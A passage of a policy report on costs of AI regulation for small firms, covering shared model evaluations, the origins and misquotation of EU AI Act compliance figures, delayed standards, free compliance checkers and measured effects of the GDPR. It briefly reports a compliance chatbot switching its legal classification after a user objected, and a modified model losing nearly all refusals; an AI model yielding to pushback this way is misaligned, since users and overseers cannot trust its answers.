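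That evaluator would see unreleased models from competing companies, which raises a confidentiality problem. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from company mergers, where people who see a competitor's secrets work in isolated rooms and stay out of related business decisions. Anthropic and AISI have also tried secure hardware that protects both the model and the test questions, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Open-weight developers have less to worry about because they intend to publish their models within weeks.

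The joint exercises by government institutes show how unequal such cooperation can be. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenya's institute built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues found that the lead institutes also ran the models in all three exercises, and they found no record of Kenya running one. Kenya's institute contributed ideas to the tests but may not have gained the means to repeat them.

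Adan and colleagues found a similar pattern in twelve African evaluation projects. Evaluators who designed the tests but didn't control the computing, data, money or model access were at best partly independent. A group of small developers could end up in the same position if a large AI company hosted their shared tests. They would do better to pay an independent host, even if a large company offered the computing for free.

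### Relying on the supplier's tests

Companies that modify an existing model could rely on tests run by the developer that trained it. This would help more companies than the other proposals, because far more companies modify models than train large ones from scratch.

The main difficulty is that a modified model may behave differently from the one the supplier tested. The altered copy of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at Prime Intellect, for example, kept its capability scores but lost nearly all its refusals. The supplier's capability results would still have been useful, but its refusal results would not. Further training on biology papers could make the capability results outdated too.

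A supplier could reduce this problem by stating which changes to its model would leave its test results valid. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar rule for audits, whose certificates would lapse after any important change to the model. A company that had further trained the supplier's model only on customer-service conversations could then repeat the refusal tests and run a few quick capability checks, instead of paying for a full programme. The example company couldn't save money this way, because it trains its own model and its customers would be relying on its tests.

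## Forecast costs of the EU AI Act for small firms, and measured effects of the GDPR

Most small AI companies build products on other companies' models, so the AI Act rules most likely to affect them are those for high-risk applications. Most forecasts of what these rules will cost are based on a single 2021 study, and people often misquote its two best-known figures. The real cost is still unknown because the main duties don't apply until December 2027. But economists have measured the effects of the GDPR, the EU data protection law that took effect in May 2018. Several found that it harmed young or small technology firms, though some of the damage faded within months.

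### What the high-risk rules require

A company that develops and sells a high-risk system has to manage the system's risks, check the training data, write technical documentation and keep logs. It has to tell customers how to use the system, make human oversight possible, and test for accuracy and security. It also needs a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures with named people responsible for following them. The company then has to show that the system meets the requirements. For most stand-alone applications, such as hiring software, it can assess this itself. A company that only uses somebody else's system has far fewer duties.

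Besides simpler paperwork, SMEs get free, priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where a company can test a product under an authority's supervision. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company that follows the agreed sandbox plan in good faith can't be fined for breaking the Act, though it remains liable for damage to other people. Assessment fees must also take a company's size into account.

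SMEs also get a lower ceiling on fines. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, an SME can be fined at most €15 million or 3% of yearly turnover, whichever is lower, so the maximum for the example company is $150,000. Under the rules for general-purpose models, the maximum is the higher of the two amounts.

### Where the 17% comes from

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated compliance costs in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which they wrote for the European Commission before it proposed the Act. They listed the tasks a company would have to do under five planned requirements, estimated the minutes each would take, and multiplied the time by a wage of €32 an hour.

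For one average AI system, this came to 343 hours of work, or €10,977. They added €12,800 for a fifth of an employee's time, €5,000 for security testing and €500 for data, which made €29,277 a year. The most expensive requirement was robustness and accuracy, at €10,733, and the cheapest was checking the training data, at €2,763. The yearly total is 17.22% of the €170,000 they assumed the system had cost to develop.

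The widely quoted percentage therefore divides a yearly cost by a one-off cost. If the full amount recurred for five years, it would total 86% of the development cost. That is unlikely, because a company learns the rules and writes most of the explanations only once, but the fifth of an employee's time alone would come to 38% over the same period.

In other ways the figure is too high. It applies to a company that does none of the required work yet, although most developers would test their product's accuracy without a law. Renda and colleagues expected existing practice and experience to reduce the cost to €18,629 by 2025, or 11% of the development cost. This discount is also a rough assumption, which gives IT, the most data-intensive industry, a 50% saving and scales other industries' savings by how much they work with data. For an IT company, that leaves about €14,600, or 8.6%.

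Most of the experts at a workshop for the study thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. Higher wages would raise the compliance cost in euros, but they would also raise the cost of developing the system, so compliance as a percentage of development cost would change less. A more serious problem for small companies is that Renda and colleagues left out lawyers' and consultants' fees because these vary so much. Start-ups without a lawyer on staff are the most likely to need that outside help.

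### Where the €400,000 comes from

The 17% doesn't include the cost of a quality management system. Renda and colleagues estimated that cost separately, for a company with 100 employees, one product and no such system. Most of the numbers came from two interviews with Koen Cobbaert, a specialist in health software at Philips, who described what a company pays to bring a medical device to market. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the workshop considered his estimates the most realistic.

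| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Setting up the quality management system | €80,100–160,100 |
| Outside audit of that system | €32,550–65,100 |
| Setting up an information security system | €30,000 |
| Outside audit of information security | €32,550 |
| Staff training and documentation of the system | €4,800 |
| Documentation of the product | €10,000–30,000 |
| Outside review of the product documentation | €3,000–7,500 |
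| One-off total | €193,000–330,050 |
| One employee to maintain the system, per year | €62,400 |
| Yearly outside audit | €9,000 |
| Total in the first year | €264,400–401,450 |

The €400,000 figure is the top of the first-year range. A company that already has a quality management system would pay €117,750–174,800 in one-off costs to upgrade it and bring one product to market.

The Act also turned out less demanding than the medical device rules that Cobbaert described. The outside audits and reviews account for €77,100–114,150 of the first-year total, but most stand-alone high-risk systems don't need them. Without them, the total falls to €187,300–287,300.

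Smaller companies don't have much lower estimated costs. Renda and colleagues assumed that half of the set-up costs are the same for every company and that the other half grows with the number of staff. A company with 50 employees would pay €216,000–319,000 in the first year, only about a fifth less than one with 100. Applied to a company with ten employees, the same method gives about €177,000–252,000. That is €17,700–25,200 per employee, compared with €2,600–4,000 in the 100-person company.

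The cost of compliance could keep the ten-person company out of the market. If it spends €1 million a year, the first year of compliance would take 18–25% of its budget. The 60-person example company would pay €225,000–335,000 to launch a high-risk product, less than 1% of its yearly spending.

These estimates predate the Digital Omnibus and its lighter quality management rules. The savings from those rules will depend on what national authorities accept from a company of ten people.

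### How the figures changed in the retelling

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation made both figures widely known. Mueller wrote in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* that a typical SME that "deploys" a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000. He was right to present €400,000 as a maximum, but a company that only deploys a system doesn't need a quality management system, because that duty falls on the company that provides it.

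The €31 billion can be reconstructed from the higher of the study's two forecasts for AI investment in the EU. That forecast adds up to €182 billion for 2021–2025, and 17.22% of that is €31.3 billion. This calculation treats every AI system as high-risk, including spam filters. Renda and colleagues assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk and that companies already did part of the required work. Their own cost figures for the same five years add up to €2.4 billion, about a thirteenth as much.

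CEPS, the think tank that led the study, made both objections in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). It also objected to the Center's claim that sectors worth €3.4 trillion were high-risk. In education, for example, the rules cover systems that assess students or decide who is admitted, but not most other educational software.

However, the CEPS study itself gives a total of €401,450, so CEPS was unfair to suggest that critics who cited €400,000 had probably just added two of its numbers together.

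The critics also had a good point about the Commission's impact assessment, which left out the cost of quality management systems. In *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), published by the Center's parent organisation, ITIF, Commission staff say that most companies that make AI already had such a system, so including the cost would be "misleading". That is plausible for a manufacturer of heart monitors but much less so for a two-year-old start-up that ranks job applicants.

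Haataja and Bryson's reply, *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, centres on this difference. They point out that the Commission relied on the study but chose to interpret some figures differently and exclude some categories of cost. Anyone who quotes a number therefore has to say which of the two documents it comes from, which the Center for Data Innovation failed to do. Haataja and Bryson also criticise the Commission's analysis and ask it to explain several points further.

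Later writers made new mistakes. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, wrote that a quality management system costs "at least €400,000" as a one-off expense. He presented the study's maximum as a minimum and counted a year of running costs as part of the set-up. He calculated that the system would take 40% of the profits of a company with €10 million in turnover and a 10% profit margin. With the study's range, the share would be 26–40% in the first year and about 7% a year after that.

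Researchers have also repeated the figures. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) presents an overhead of up to 17% of development costs as the €400,000 "put differently", but these are separate costs. For the €170,000 system in the study, €400,000 would be more than twice the development cost. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) describes the 17% as a share of a system's "total expense", which would also include the cost of running and selling it.

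The €31 billion figure appeared again in the headline of a March 2026 article, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, by the head of the industry group DIGITALEUROPE (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026). The article is about makers of machines and medical devices, so its figure may have a different basis, but the source needs checking before the figure is treated as new evidence.

All these figures are for companies that comply. Some of the people Renda and colleagues interviewed said they might avoid making regulated systems. Yew and colleagues expect other companies to look for gaps in the law, for instance by having a person formally approve every recommendation so that the software arguably doesn't act autonomously. In both cases the company pays nothing to comply, but the public loses a product in the first case and the law's protection in the second.

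### Missing standards and the postponement

A small company can comply much more cheaply if it has exact instructions, which technical standards are supposed to provide for the AI Act. Once the Commission has officially recognised a standard, authorities presume that a company following it meets the matching legal requirement. Without a recognised standard, the company has to design its own method and be ready to defend it.

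The standards are late. By October 2025, the European standards bodies had published 15 of the 45 standards they planned, and the Commission had recognised none. Toffaletti (2025), head of the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, gives these counts in *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*. He was arguing for a delay on behalf of small companies, but the counts are easy to check.

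Other promised help was mostly missing too. In May 2025, only Spain had a sandbox ready, and ten countries had not proposed a law to create one. Only eight countries had clearly named the authorities that would supervise companies and answer their questions.

*Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that about 35 standards are planned and that implementing just one takes 6–12 months. Most duties were originally due to start in August 2026, before many companies could have finished this work.

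The Digital Omnibus therefore moved the deadline to December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Toffaletti had wanted enforcement against SMEs to start six months after the standards, sandboxes and guidance were ready. Lawmakers instead chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan around but don't move if the standards are late again. A company that takes a year to implement a standard needs the standard by December 2026 to meet the first deadline.

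The Omnibus proposal, as published by the Council of the EU, also included wider use of sandboxes and real-world tests, plus an EU-level sandbox that the AI Office would set up from 2028. The EU-level sandbox would come too late to help a company prepare hiring software for December 2027.

Another change in the proposal could be more useful to such a company, because it would let developers of any AI system use sensitive personal data, with safeguards, to find and correct bias. A company usually has to know which applicants belong to an ethnic minority to test whether its software disadvantages them, and data protection law makes this information hard to use.

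Because of the delay, there is still little evidence of what companies of different sizes actually spend. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief, reports that developers of high-risk systems have trouble getting the information they need for compliance, especially when they build on open-source models. A developer can't document a model's training data if the supplier never described it. This is a serious problem for small firms, which often choose open-source models because they are free.

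### Whether free compliance checkers help

A company that can't afford a lawyer may turn to a website that promises to check its compliance for free. One such tool, run by artificialintelligenceact.eu, had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) collected 45 checkers and selected 12 to assess that were popular, publicly available and based on the final text of the Act.

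Eight of the 12 are questionnaires, two are chatbots, and two analyse technical material such as test results or a model's documentation. The team wrote six test cases:

- an employer that uses emotion recognition at work, which is prohibited
- software that screens job applications, which is high-risk
- a customer-service chatbot for an online shop, which has transparency duties
- a general-purpose model offered to other companies
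- a spam filter, which has hardly any duties
- a model used only for research, which is outside the Act

Tao and colleagues ran all six cases through the eight questionnaires and analysed the 48 resulting reports. They measured which parts of the law the tools cover, how firmly the reports state their conclusions, and whether they tell users what to do. The study gives no accuracy rate because the team didn't define a single correct legal answer for each case, since the right answer often depends on details and exceptions.

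The checkers are best at sorting systems into categories. Ten of the 12 cover the prohibited practices and the definition of high-risk systems, but only four or five cover each of the main duties for high-risk systems, such as data governance, record-keeping and cybersecurity. The six questionnaires that adapt to the user's answers, including the European Commission's own, cover none of those duties. Coverage of general-purpose models has a similar but smaller gap, as nine checkers deal with whether a model carries systemic risk and six with the duties that follow.

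The reports were also vague. On average, 65% of their sentences contained a word such as "may" or "likely", compared with 13–23% in collections of text that linguists have used to study hedging. Some caution is right, since a questionnaire can't cover everything about a product, but the reports often didn't specify which missing fact would settle the matter. Of 220 sentences with words like "must" or "should", 168 gave no practical instruction. Most of these named a legal duty, which is useful, but didn't explain how to fulfil it.

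Some of the tools' answers were clearly wrong. One checker classified any real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the ban covers only police use in public places. A chatbot checker classified a high-risk system as prohibited when the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, but correctly when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, it changed its answer from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. None of the 12 tools checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent.

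A free checker is still worth an hour of a small company's time, because most AI products aren't high-risk, and a company that learns early that its own isn't can avoid a lot of worry and legal fees. The company should confirm the result if its product relates to hiring, credit, education or biometrics. The checker saves little for a company whose product is high-risk, because most of the expense in the 2021 estimates comes from setting up and running a quality management system.

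Marino and Lane argue that software will eventually have to do this work too, by checking an AI system continuously and repairing whatever breaks the rules. They consider it especially important that such software doesn't classify a non-compliant system as compliant. Today's checkers are far from able to do this, since most don't examine the system at all.

### What economists measured after the GDPR

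The GDPR covers almost every company that handles personal data about people in the EU. Economists can compare what happened before and after it took effect in May 2018, or compare European firms with American ones.

Jia, Jin and Wagman, in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), compared deals for technology start-ups in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. Relative to the American figures, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6%, and the amount raised in an average deal fell by 39.6%. The declines were largest for the youngest companies. But the study covers only the first few months, when nobody knew how strictly regulators would enforce the law, so some investors may have waited.

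In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave the store and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

The exits probably did less harm than their number suggests, since an app store contains many products that hardly anybody uses. The missing new apps are a greater loss, because some of them would have become popular. Janssen and colleagues used a model of the market to estimate that the benefit consumers get from apps would be about a third lower in the long run, though this is less certain than the counts of exits and new apps. The Play Store is a worldwide market, so there is no clean comparison group for measuring the GDPR's effect, and Google's own changes to the store may explain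 some of the exits.

The clearest temporary effect was on the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked which suppliers more than 27,000 websites used. One week after the GDPR took effect, the websites had cut their use of them by 15% for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep large suppliers, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%. Both overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, and the effect lasted only in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

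In *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), Chen, Frey and Presidente used company accounts from 61 countries and 34 industries. They found that the GDPR reduced profits by about 8% and sales by about 2% at companies that served European consumers. Profits at small technology companies fell by almost twice the average, while large technology companies were barely affected.

Politicians often say that the GDPR raised European companies' data costs by 20% relative to American ones. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, quoted this figure in a recent speech, according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*. It also appears in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), where Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. They found that the GDPR led European companies to store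 26% less data and process 15% less than comparable American ones.

The 20% is an inference from that behaviour of the average increase in the price of data that would lead companies to cut back by this much. It doesn't mean that a company's total costs rose by 20%, because data is only one of its expenses. Lawmakers also wanted some of the fall in storage, since the GDPR requires companies to collect no more data than they need.

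These figures all exclude the value of better privacy. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) argue in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* that the GDPR also pushed companies to modernise their computer systems, manage risks better and develop new ways to analyse data without exposing individuals. Those benefits could be large, but a start-up that closes after losing its funding in the first year would not receive them.

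### How far this evidence applies to AI rules

The GDPR is a reasonable guide to the high-risk rules, which also apply to many small companies with few lawyers. The sharp fall in new apps is especially relevant because some developers told Renda and colleagues they might respond in a similar way. A forecast of compliance costs can't include that loss, since a product that nobody develops has no compliance costs. The total effect should be smaller than the GDPR's, though, if only about a tenth of AI systems are high-risk.

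The GDPR's measured effects are a much weaker guide to the effects of model evaluation rules. A two-person company falls under the GDPR as soon as it stores its customers' names, whereas the EU's testing rules normally reach only companies that can pay for a very large training run. The GDPR's average effect on millions of ordinary firms is therefore of little use for predicting how testing rules would affect a few unusually well-funded ones.

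Another difference is that the GDPR raised the ongoing cost of using data. The cost of evaluating models hardly depends on the number of customers, and a company can reduce it by releasing fewer models.

The websites' behaviour may apply better to AI. Many of them dropped small suppliers because they didn't want to be responsible for somebody else's violation, and large suppliers seemed safer. A bank buying an AI model could reason the same way and prefer OpenAI or Google to a developer with 60 staff, even if the small developer has met all its legal duties or is exempt from them. An exemption then wouldn't protect the small developer's sales, and a published safety report from a respected outside evaluator might help more.

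The early effects of a regulation can fade. Google and Facebook made gains in the first week of the GDPR, but these mostly didn't last. The Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models for only a few months. A fall in investment in small European AI developers in late 2026 would therefore be a reason for concern, but it would take at least another year of data to tell whether the new rules had done lasting damage.
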